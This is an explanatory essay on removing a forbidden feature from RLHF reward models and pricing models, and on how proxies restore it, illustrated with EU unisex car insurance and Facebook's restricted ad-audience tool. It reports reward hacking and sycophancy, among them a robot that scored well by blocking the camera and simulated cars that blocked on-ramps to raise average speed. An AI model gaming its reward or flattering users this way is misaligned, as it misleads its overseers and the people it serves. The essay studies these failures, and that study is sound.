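# Removing a forbidden objective from a learned reward, and whether proxies bring it back

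## What a learned reward is and what can be removed from it

Many AI systems learn from a score. When a task has a checkable answer, such as a program that must pass its tests, developers can compute the score directly. Most of what a chatbot does cannot be checked this way, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate people's judgements of quality. They then use its scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) counts it among the important tools for deploying current systems. Some developers replace the human judges with AI judges and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

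If raters tend to prefer long answers, or answers that agree with them, the fitted score will be higher for such answers, and training a model to raise that score will make its answers longer or more agreeable. The usual remedy is to remove the unwanted feature, where a feature is any measurable property of an output or a person, such as length, confidence or sex. Insurers and advertisers tried this earlier with sex and race, and the statistical explanation of why it sometimes fails is older still.

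### From comparisons to a score

Raters find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one or to grade one in isolation, so most preference data consists of pairs. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, a language model that has already learned from good demonstrations produces two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and a labeller picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, then supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the scores fix the odds of winning:

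P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the logistic curve. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%.

To estimate the scores, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. That means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer that won and y_l the one that lost. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. This connection is useful because statisticians know well what dropping a variable does to a regression.

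The formula uses only differences in score. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, so the score has no natural zero and does not measure absolute quality. *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's textbook points out that the score also combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single number. The rater gives no reasons for a choice. If the winning answer was more accurate, longer and more flattering than the loser, the comparison is equally good evidence of a taste for accuracy, length or flattery. Only pairs in which neither answer leads on all three properties can separate them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that more data of the same kind need not help, because many different reward functions explain the same preferences and a spurious feature can be indistinguishable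 from a relevant one.

### Training a policy against the score

The model that developers train to produce high-scoring outputs is the policy. It starts as a copy of some earlier model, the reference policy, and the training objective includes a penalty for straying from it:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The expectation E is taken over prompts and the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

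This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Practical training only approximates the solution, but its form shows what training does. Every answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and the multiplication can turn a faint lean in the labels into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The fitted scores then differ by only 0.2. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives the longer one 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05.

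Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general version of this. Take any feature g of an answer. Under light training, its average shifts by roughly

(1/β) · Cov(g, r)

with the covariance computed over the reference policy's answers. (For heavier training an exact formula holds, with the exponential of r/β in place of r.) The reward does not have to contain g at all for this to bite. Whatever tends to accompany high scores becomes more common, and whatever accompanies low scores becomes rarer. The formula also has a mild side: a behaviour that the reference policy always shows, or never shows, has no covariance with anything and does not move.

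Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward in ways its designers did not want. In one well-known case, a robot earned a high score from its reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts this case and gives the first formal definition, under which two reward functions are hackable relative to each other if some change of policy raises one while lowering the other. This standard is extremely demanding, because only a constant reward is unhackable over the full range of randomised policies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more usable definition. It starts from a reward that correlates with true quality under a reference policy, and defines hacking as optimising that reward and ending up with lower true quality than the reference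 policy had. In the paper's traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, a sensible proxy for short journeys given how people normally drive. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The penalty helped somewhat in the same experiments. In the language-model test, which used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality, the reference policy scored 16.37, the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16, and the policy trained with the usual KL penalty scored 16.81.

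A policy that becomes both more useful overall and more flattering has not hacked its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' test, because true quality has gone up. Its developers may still object to the flattery. A separate term, "forbidden objective", is therefore useful for something the trained system must not pursue or favour, whether or not any single feature captures it.

### An input, an effect and an aim

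A rule against favouring one sex, or against flattery, may forbid an input, such as sex as a variable in an insurer's formula; an effect, such as men ending up paying more; or an aim, such as pleasing whoever rates the system. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, makes similar distinctions in a survey of the legal and technical literature. Tschantz uses one term for a forbidden attribute that goes unused and another, "bottom line impact", for decisions that correlate with the attribute anyway. Tschantz treats intentions separately and doubts that any single definition covers all of these.

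Removing the input can leave the effect where it was. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports a test on the Adult data, a census extract that researchers use to predict whether a person has a high income. The experimenters trained several standard algorithms with the gender variable and again without it. Accuracy barely changed, and neither did the disparate impact, which compares how often women and men receive the favourable prediction. Other columns carried enough information about gender to make up for the missing one. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) had already named this "redundant encoding", with the example that deleting the fields for sex and for romantic interest from a Facebook profile almost surely fails to hide that its owner is gay. A permitted feature that predicts the forbidden one and can do its work is a proxy. (Writers on reward hacking often call the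 whole imperfect reward a proxy, which is a different use of the word.)

An effect can disappear even though its cause remains. In *Fairness-aware machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2017) imagines software that ranks every job applicant of nationality X above every applicant of nationality Y. If the employer can interview everyone, the invitations show no disparity. The ranking is still completely biased, though, and the disparity returns as soon as there are too few interview places for all the applicants.

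Removing an aim also doesn't guarantee that its effect will change. Even if raters have no wish to please or to spare anyone's feelings, they may still prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake, because a rater who shares the mistake will think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement, and conjecture that it is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Whatever the raters' motives, higher scores for agreeing answers are common. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a user's error, and the agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

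An input is the easiest of these to check, because anyone with access to the data can see whether the column is there. Checking an effect requires outcome data broken down by an attribute that the rule may have barred everyone from collecting. An aim doesn't appear as a column in the data, so a developer has to infer it from what the system does across many situations.

### Where a fix can act

A subtractive fix deletes or cancels something without adding a new goal. Developers can apply one at several points between the raw data and the finished policy.

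A developer can start with the inputs, by dropping the variable or hiding the relevant text from the reward model. The developer can also filter, reweight or relabel the training examples so that the winning answers stop being longer, or more agreeable, than the losing ones. A third option is to change the model's internal representation, the arrays of numbers into which it converts a text before scoring it. Concept erasure alters those numbers until nobody can recover a given attribute from them.

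At the far end sits the reward score itself. Lamparth and colleagues treat several published methods as versions of one operation, which is to estimate how strongly the score depends on a feature and subtract that much of the feature:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

with φ the feature (the number of words, say) and g its estimated weight. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction of the same shape for flattery, a penalty on agreement that applies only where the user is wrong. It needs an automatic detector of agreement, and they warn that any such detector is noisy, so that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

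The remaining option is to remove what causes the behaviour to be rewarded. For example, if agreement is rewarded partly because the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, a developer can have someone else judge them. This removes one way of earning a high score without changing the formula for the score.

Deleting part of a reward carries its own risk, as a toy example from Skalse and colleagues shows. A robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the owner leaves only the kitchen out of the reward, the omission is harmless in their strict sense, because the robot never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the owner leaves out the bedroom too, a clean attic alone outscores a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer. Omission is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single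 room that remains.

### The arithmetic of leaving a feature out

Let a judgement depend on a permitted feature P and a forbidden feature F, with weights b_P and b_F plus random noise. Someone deletes F from the data and fits the regression again. The weight on P becomes

b_P + b_F · Cov(F, P)/Var(P)

The extra term is called omitted-variable bias. The coefficient on P includes both P's own contribution and the part of F's contribution that P can predict. More data does not shrink the extra term.

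Žliobaitė works an example with ten invented people whose salary is 1,000, plus 100 per year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. An analyst who leaves out immigrant status gets a formula of 602 plus 128 per year. The extra 28 per year comes from the penalty on immigrants, who have less schooling in this data (4 years on average against 6.6), so the formula overstates the value of education. The average gap between natives and immigrants falls from 760 in the original salaries to 333 under the analyst's formula. Schooling alone would justify a gap of 260, so about 73 of the 500 penalty remains. Žliobaitė's conclusion that leaving the variable out is likely to amplify discrimination is therefore too strong for these ten people. However, the omission also harms some natives, whom the original penalty did not affect. A native with one year of schooling earned 1,100, but the new formula recommends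 730. Žliobaitė's remedy, known as neutralising, is to fit the model with immigrant status included and then replace that term with a constant, which restores the correct 100 per year.

A simpler example shows how much a proxy can recover. Suppose F and P each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the judgement depends only on F, so the true weights are 1 on F and 0 on P. Removing F gives P a weight of 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The new score, 0.6 × P, has a variance of 0.36, so the proxy has recovered 36% of the variance of F. In general, the recovered share is the square of the correlation. This is why 73 out of 500, or 15%, remained in the salary example, where the correlation between immigrant status and schooling is about 0.38 in absolute value.

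The figure also applies to training a policy. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, light training shifts F in proportion to its covariance with the reward. That covariance was 1 when the reward was F, and it is 0.36 when the reward is 0.6 × P. Training still increases F, at about a third of the former rate, even though the reward has no F term.

One proxy with a correlation of 0.6 is fairly conspicuous. A crowd of poor ones can do better. Suppose each proxy equals F plus its own independent noise of variance 4. Averaging n of them leaves F intact and cuts the noise to 4/n, so the best combination recovers a share of

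1/(1 + 4/n) = n/(n + 4)

of F's variance. One proxy recovers 20%, four recover half, and sixteen recover 80%. With sixteen, the regression puts a weight of only 0.05 on each, so an auditor who inspects the features one at a time will find nothing worth removing. A browsing history or a page of prose offers far more than sixteen such hints.

The calculation depends on the noise being independent. If the errors of any two proxies correlate at 0.25, no number of them recovers more than half. The calculation also assumes a learner that extracts all the predictive value from the data, and real training falls somewhat short of that. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) argues for revisiting the common scepticism about simple deletion, because models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and yet differ substantially in how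 fairly they treat groups. A model that rebuilds the forbidden feature may be only one of several that fit the data.

The extra term in the formula is a product, so it disappears if either factor is zero. A proxy therefore takes over only if the labels or scores still reward the forbidden outcome after the named feature is removed (b_F is not zero) and at least one remaining feature correlates with the removed one (Cov(F, P) is not zero). If the invented society had never underpaid immigrants, or if immigrants and natives had the same schooling, the analyst's deletion would have left the weight on education at exactly 100.

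Tschantz distinguishes a proxy that a corrected model uses because the forbidden attribute is missing from one that it would have used anyway. Comparing the proxy's weight before and after the deletion shows which kind it is. In the cleaner case above, P's weight rose from 0 to 0.6, so the model clearly began using P because the attribute was deleted.

The incentive can also arise without prejudice in the labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a model that scores applicants without a measure of their public service, which is relevant to the job and assumed to be more common among women. Features that shift with gender then stand in for the missing measure, so the model's scores change when an experimenter changes an applicant's gender, even though every label was fair. From outside, this looks the same as bias in the labels. Deleting more features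 would be a poor response, because the problem is a missing measure.

The condition about correlates is harder to check for a policy than for a regression. A regression works with a fixed table of people, whereas a policy produces its own outputs and can reach combinations that hardly occurred in the data. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that moves a policy from one bias to another without improving true quality. They attribute the danger to the difference between the outputs on which developers test a correction and the outputs that training later produces. The traffic simulation shows how large this difference can be. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp, so records of ordinary driving contain almost nothing about how doing so affects average speed.

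## Sex removed from European car insurance prices

An insurer sets prices from a fixed table, as a regression requires, with one row per customer and columns for the car, the driver and past claims. Since the end of 2012, insurers in the European Union have not been allowed to let one of those columns, the customer's sex, affect what anyone pays on a new contract. The case is fairly clean because the forbidden feature is a single recorded fact and economists can calculate prices with and without it.

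### The ruling and what it left alone

A European directive of 2004 required unisex insurance prices, but its Article 5(2) let member states exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two men challenged the exemption. The men paid more for life insurance than women of the same age, according to *Injustice by Generalization*. On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. The directive aimed at unisex prices and treated men and women as comparable for that purpose, so the judges held that an exemption with no end date worked against that aim. Their argument did not depend on whether the insurers' statistics were right.

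The dispute was about life insurance, and Belgian law already barred insurers from using sex to set motor premiums. German law allowed this, so the ruling changed car insurance there.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers may still collect and store a customer's sex, use it to calculate reserves, and aim advertising at men or women to influence who buys. They may also keep factors that correlate with sex, as long as these are "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission allows engine size, for example, even though men on average drive more powerful cars, but rules out a driver's height or weight. The law firm Pinsent Masons told its clients that shoe size would be an unlawful proxy for sex, and warned that even a statistically justified surcharge for builders could be indirect discrimination,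 because most builders are men. Under the directive, an insurer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

This test determines which factors are acceptable, but it doesn't limit how heavily an insurer may weight them. Engine power affects the damage a car can do, but removing sex from the formula can increase the weight given to engine power for reasons unrelated to that damage.

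### When a permitted factor stands in for sex

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give the definition of proxy discrimination that best fits this problem. A neutral-looking practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and its usefulness to the firm must come at least partly from that disproportionate harm. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurance pricing model that considers whether a customer shops at a men's clothing store. Shopping there does not make anyone a worse driver, but it predicts claims because it predicts sex.

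The second half of the definition separates proxy discrimination from a merely unequal outcome. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer added applicants' genetic data to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. The surcharge also falls mostly on Black applicants, but adding race to the model would leave membership about as predictive as before, assuming that income or access to healthcare explains any racial difference in life expectancy. The surcharge therefore affects racial groups unequally, but it is not proxy discrimination by race.

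One way to test whether a permitted factor is a proxy is to add the forbidden trait to the model and see whether the factor loses predictive power. A factor that loses only some of it, as engine power may, is partly a genuine risk factor and partly a proxy.

This can happen without anyone intending it. An insurer may train a model only to predict claims, and the fitting procedure will put weight on whatever correlates with them. In mid-twentieth-century redlining, by contrast, American banks and insurers refused to serve Black neighbourhoods, often because of who lived there. Prince and Schwarcz think unintended use of proxies is virtually inevitable when the forbidden trait is "directly predictive", meaning that it carries information about the outcome that no permitted data capture more directly. Deleting the obvious proxies then shifts the weight to less obvious ones.

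It isn't clear how far this applies to sex and driving. Prince and Schwarcz rate the risk as lowest where a trait predicts the outcome only through something else the firm could measure. If young men have more accidents because they drive faster or later at night, an insurer that records speed and time of day gains less from knowing a driver's sex or using proxies for it. They add that more data can also increase the risk by making the forbidden trait easier to infer.

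### Averaging sex out

Suppose that claims justify an annual premium, in euros, of

300 + 2 × (engine power in kW) + 80 if the driver is male.

Half of the customers are men, the average car has 80 kW, and each additional kilowatt makes it half a percentage point more likely that the driver is a man. An insurer that drops sex and fits the formula again will get

308 + 2.4 × (engine power in kW).

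The additional €0.40 per kilowatt is half a percent of the €80 male surcharge, and is omitted-variable bias in its simplest form. If two drivers' cars differed by 40 kW, their premiums used to differ by €80 because of the engine, and now differ by €96. The driver of the more powerful car pays the extra €16 for probably being male, even if that driver is a woman.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to avoid this. The insurer first fits the formula with sex included, so that sex accounts for its own effect and engine power gets a weight of 2. The insurer keeps that weight. It then enters the same value for sex for every customer, namely the average. With half the customers male, everyone pays half of the €80 surcharge, and the price becomes

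340 + 2 × (engine power in kW).

Žliobaitė applied the same neutralising step to salaries. Some designers of reward models do something similar when they fit a separate score for length and then discard it. In insurance, the average of the sex term has to stay in the formula. If the insurer only deleted the term after fitting, it would charge €300 plus €2 per kilowatt and fall €40 short on the average policy.

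Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2022) generalised the idea to pricing models of any form. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) defines the terms. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a customer with permitted characteristics x and sex d. If an insurer leaves sex out, the resulting price is called the "unawareness price".

μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(d | x)

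where the sum runs over both sexes. This is an average of the male price and the female price, weighted by how likely each sex is for a customer with those characteristics. The discrimination-free price replaces that probability with one that is the same for everybody, usually the share of each sex in the whole portfolio:

μ*(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P*(d)

In the running example, 60% of people with 100 kW cars are men. The unawareness price for such a car is 300 + 200 + 0.6 × 80 = €548, and the discrimination-free price is €540. Among people with 60 kW cars, 40% are men, so the unawareness price is €452 and the discrimination-free price is €460.

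For an additive formula like this one, averaging the prices and entering an average value for sex give the same result. Many insurance formulas multiply their terms instead, so the results differ. If a woman's price is €400 and a man's is €576, the average price is €488, but a multiplicative formula with sex set halfway gives √(400 × 576) = €480. With equal numbers of men and women, the insurer would lose €8 per policy.

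Competition favours the unawareness price because it is the most accurate prediction available from the permitted data. In the example, an insurer that charges the neutral €460 for a 60 kW car can lose the customer to a rival that charges €452, which still covers the average claims of people with such cars. The rival can arrive at that price without considering sex. The first insurer also attracts drivers of 100 kW cars by charging €540, although their claims average €548.

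### One German insurer's contracts

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, examined the size of the effect using the 2011 contracts of one German car insurer. They kept only liability policies with a single permitted driver, so that the policyholder's sex was certain to be the driver's. This left roughly 25,000 men and 13,000 women. They then compared prices from a full model that included sex, prices from a model refitted without it, and neutral prices calculated by Pope and Sydnor's method.

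The study fitted all three to the premiums the insurer had charged, because the portfolio contained too few accidents to recover a pricing formula from claims. In a simulation, fitting to prices and fitting to claims gave the same weights. The study therefore estimates what deletion would do if the insurer's old prices reflected risk well. It does not measure what German insurers charged after the ban.

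Under the full model, a woman aged 21 to 25 paid €129 less a year than a man with the same car, home region and driving record. But sex made almost no difference to the price for most of adult life, and women over 65 generally paid more. The table combines these price gaps with the correlation between sex and engine power at each age. Its last column gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap engine power alone could restore if the insurer dropped sex and set a separate weight on engine power for each age group. The restored share is the square of the correlation.

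| Age | Women's premium compared with similar men's | Correlation of sex with engine power | Gap that engine power could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–20 | €85 less | 0.03 | under €1 |
| 21–25 | €129 less | 0.31 | €12 |
| 26–30 | €9 less | 0.27 | under €1 |
| 41–45 | €8 more | 0.19 | under €1 |
| 61–65 | €3 more | 0.16 | under €1 |
| 71–75 | €37 more | 0.20 | €1 |

A proxy can restore a price difference between men and women only if it correlates with sex and there is a difference to restore. The youngest drivers have a price difference, but the men and women in this small group drive cars of about equal power. The men's cars are about four years older on average, so the age of the car could still act as a proxy. Among drivers in their late twenties, the correlation with sex is nearly as high as among those aged 21 to 25, but there is hardly any price difference to restore.

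This agrees with Aseervatham and colleagues' main result. For the middle age groups, the prices from simple deletion were almost identical to the neutral ones. The two differed for young and old drivers, and most for young women, who would pay noticeably less under deletion. The paper shows these differences in a chart but does not give amounts in euros. Engine power is only one possible proxy. At ages 21 to 25, sex also correlates with the age of the car (0.19) and with how long the driver has owned it (0.16). If these three measures were independent, they could together restore about 16% of the €129, or €20. For drivers in their seventies, the €1 from engine power is too little to explain much of a deviation. Distance driven, which correlates with sex at 0.17 at that age, could add about another €1.

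The amount restored also depends on how flexible the formula is. With one weight on engine power for all ages, dropping sex raised that weight by 4%, from €0.294 to €0.306 per kilowatt. On average, cars driven by men aged 21 to 25 had 19 kW more power than those driven by women of that age, so the increase restored about 23 cents of a €129 gap. The increase was small because the single weight had to suit every age, and at most ages sex barely affected the price. When the weights could vary with age, dropping sex raised the weight for the youngest group by 10%, from €2.10 to €2.31. According to the paper, insurers could very easily strengthen proxies in this way, just by adding combinations of factors they already use.

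Dropping sex barely reduced the model's fit. Adjusted R², which measures how much of the variation in premiums the model accounts for, fell from 0.7475 to 0.7418. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that proxies may be the reason, but their estimates at least partly support a simpler explanation, that sex had little influence on most people's premiums to begin with. Only about 4% of policyholders were in the group that matters here, those aged 21 to 25, so overall fit could stay nearly the same whether or not proxies had replaced sex in setting their premiums.

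This comparison also cannot detect age acting as a proxy for sex. The authors calculated the neutral price by averaging over the sexes within each age group, and women were about 62% of drivers aged 21 to 25, against 35% of the whole portfolio. Young drivers of both sexes got a lower price because many of the others their age were women. Under the discrimination-free price of Lindholm and colleagues, which uses the same share of women for everybody, drivers in this group would pay about €35 more. Age is a true risk factor, but part of its weight here reflects sex, and both of the prices that the study compares include that part.

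### Occupation in British quotes

The German formula did not include occupation, which British insurers use. McDonald compared UK motor insurance quotes from before and after the ban for six occupations and four ages. Changes in premiums followed the sex make-up of the occupation at age 21, but not at the older ages.

Fitch replied that occupation is a genuine risk factor. That may well be true, and under the Commission's guidelines it would probably be enough to justify asking for a customer's job, but it explains the pattern less well. A builder who drives a loaded van at dawn was as risky before the ban as after, so earlier prices should already have reflected any genuine difference between occupations. Yet prices changed at the time of the ban, in line with the proportion of men in each job, and only at the age when the sexes differ most in risk. A pricing formula would produce this pattern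 if occupation had taken on part of the weight previously given to sex.

A stronger version of Fitch's argument is that insurers had more reason to study occupation closely once they could no longer use sex, and may have found real differences they had previously ignored. Quotes alone cannot test this because they include prices but not the claims behind them. Someone with claims data could apply Prince and Schwarcz's test by adding sex back to the model and checking how much of the new weight on occupation remains. With only six occupations, a couple of unusual ones could also affect the result considerably.

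### Measuring the proxy part of a price

Abootalebi and colleagues designed a method for running such a check on an existing pricing model. They split the effect of any permitted factor in two. The direct part is the change in price when the factor changes and the assumed probability of being male or female stays fixed. The proxy part is the change that comes solely from that probability. When sex has two values and h(x) is the probability that a customer with characteristics x is a woman, the proxy part for a factor x_i is

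(∂h/∂x_i) · (μ(x, woman) − μ(x, man))

In the earlier example, each extra kilowatt lowers the probability that the driver is a woman by 0.005, and the price for women is €80 lower than for men. The proxy part is therefore 0.005 × €80 = €0.40 per kilowatt, and the direct part is €2. Like the omitted-variable term, the proxy part is zero if either factor is zero.

They first applied this to a public car insurance portfolio from a 2015 pricing competition. Women's expected claims for property damage were about 33% below those of comparable men, but age was the only factor that clearly predicted a customer's sex, and it did so weakly. The proxy effect of age was small compared with its direct effect. The researchers then artificially reassigned the customers' sex to make its link with age about ten times as strong. The proxy effect also grew about tenfold, but the direct effect still dominated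 overall. In the original data, the proxy effect was large relative to the direct effect for some policies, though many of these had prices that hardly changed with age.

The second portfolio had about 172,600 records and eleven rating factors, whose meaning the insurer kept confidential. The type of insurance is also undisclosed, so these may not be car policies. Women had 7.7% more claims than comparable men. A model using all eleven factors guessed a customer's sex correctly 58% of the time, only a little better than chance. Changing one characteristic at a time for 1,000 customers changed the price by a median of 9.6% of the average premium through the direct part and 0.24% through the proxy part.

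In that portfolio, customers in category E of one factor had fewer claims, but they were also more likely to be women, who had more claims. Leaving sex out therefore slightly reduced the discount for category E. A proxy can shrink a difference between groups as well as restore it, so comparing men's and women's average premiums is a poor test for proxies.

These results count against the idea that a proxy always restores most of what a ban removes. But the portfolios have only around a dozen conventional rating factors, and in the first one the authors estimated a customer's sex from age alone. Prince and Schwarcz mention models with more than 70,000 variables. Neither portfolio tests how much that many weak proxies could recover together.

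### What neutralising costs

An insurer has to know its customers' sex to average it out. The Commission's guidelines appear to allow this, since insurers may collect a customer's sex and use it in aggregate calculations as long as individual prices do not differ because of it. Prince and Schwarcz, who write about American law, caution that a rule making firms include race in a model might face a constitutional challenge, even if its purpose was to remove the effect of race from the result. They also worry that a firm that has measured how well a forbidden trait predicts costs will be tempted to use the trait deliberately, and that customers may find the measurement offensive. A regulator might also lack the expertise to check that a firm had performed the procedure honestly on a complicated machine-learning model.

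Aseervatham and colleagues note that neutral prices also predict less accurately than prices from simple deletion, which still contain some of the information about sex. They expect insurers to choose deletion for that reason whenever the law forbids only direct use. Banning every factor that correlates with sex would reduce accuracy further, because it would discard the genuine €2 per kilowatt along with the spurious €0.40. Pope and Sydnor present their method as a way to remove proxy effects while losing less accuracy.

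Prince and Schwarcz also discuss a less demanding rule, which would require a plausible causal story for each important factor. New York's insurance regulator adopted something like it in 2019 for life insurers that use outside data. Such a rule would exclude the men's clothing store. But a factor with a causal link to the outcome can still act partly as a proxy, although Prince and Schwarcz write that it cannot. Engine power in the running example has a plausible causal story, and one-sixth of its weight still comes from sex. A factor can also pass the European test of a "true risk factor" while acting partly as a proxy.

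Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that regulators calculate both prices for a given market and prescribe a method only if the difference is large enough to matter. Based on their German figures, the case for intervention would depend almost entirely on young and old drivers. Regulators would still need each customer's sex to compare the prices, so if an insurer stopped recording it after the ban, its proxies would be much harder to detect.

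## Facebook's advertising tool without demographic inputs

Facebook has far more data about each person than the dozen or so facts that car insurers use to set prices. In 2019 it offered advertisers over 1,000 demographic, behavioural and interest-based attributes, and its own algorithms could also use data on the ads, apps and pages people interacted with. That year the company removed age, gender and several other fields from one of these algorithms for certain kinds of ad, and kept the old version for other ads. Outsiders could therefore put the same data through both versions, which is rarely possible with commercial systems.

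### The 2019 settlement

The algorithm is part of a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, and Facebook matches them to user accounts. The tool then selects the other users who have the most in common with the people on the list.

Between 2016 and 2018, civil rights groups, a trade union and individual users brought five legal actions against Facebook over ads for housing, jobs and credit, where American law prohibits discrimination. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented some of the complainants. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), the complainants objected that advertisers could exclude people by sex, age or neighbourhood, and that Lookalike Audiences could disadvantage the same groups indirectly.

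Facebook settled in March 2019. In *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising*, its chief operating officer, Sandberg (2019), announced that housing, employment and credit advertisers could no longer target people by age, gender or zip code. The detailed terms, in the ACLU's *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief*, also barred the Lookalike tool from considering a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or membership of Facebook Groups, or the profile field "interested in", where users could say whether they were interested in men or women. But the same clause let the tool keep using other behaviour, and gave ads, apps, pages and pixels (trackers on other companies' websites) as examples. Facebook named the restricted version Special Ad Audiences.

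The removed fields do not include race. Facebook does not ask users for their race, as Zang points out in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, but until August 2020 it inferred a "multicultural affinity" from their behaviour. The settlement could therefore remove only correlates of race, the most obvious of which was zip code.

### The same list through both tools

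In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested the two tools between October and December 2019, after the deadline for Facebook's changes. They used public voter records to make source lists whose demographic makeup they knew. They then gave each list to both tools and chose the smallest audience available, 1% of the US population or about 2.3 million users.

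To measure gender and age, the researchers bought ads and used Facebook's report of who had seen them. They needed to run the same ad with both tools, but Facebook automatically detects job and housing ads and forces them into the restricted system. It does not check whether an ad labeled as a job ad really is one, so they advertised Google's search engine, labeling the ad as a job ad for the restricted tool and leaving the label off for the other.

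Seven lists of 10,000 New York voters ranged from no men to all men. The all-female list produced an audience of 96.1% women with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. The all-male list produced over 99% men with the old tool and over 95% with the new one. Switching from an all-female to an all-male list moved the share of men by about 95 percentage points before the demographic inputs were removed and about 86 after, so roughly nine-tenths of the effect remained. In the German insurance data, by comparison, engine power could restore only about a tenth of the price gap between young men and women.

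The results for age were similar. The test used six lists, each limited to one age bracket, and both tools produced audiences whose ages followed that of the list. The average age of the audience changed most for the list of people over 65, falling by up to six years.

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used its estimates of audience size. They drew a source list of 10,000 white voters and a separate reference list of 900,000 white voters from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and did the same for Black voters. Facebook's planning tool estimates how many people an ad can reach each day and lets advertisers exclude one audience from another. In the paper's example, Facebook could reach 81,000 people on the white reference list and 397,000 people in an audience built from white voters. Excluding the reference list reduced that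 audience's reach to 360,000. The other 37,000 people must be in both groups, so the audience included about 46% of the reachable people on the white reference list. The researchers repeated the exclusion with the Black reference list for comparison. They measured political skew the same way, using registered Democrats and Republicans.

| Source list | Tool | Share of the same group's reference list in the audience | Share of the other group's reference list | Ratio |
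|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

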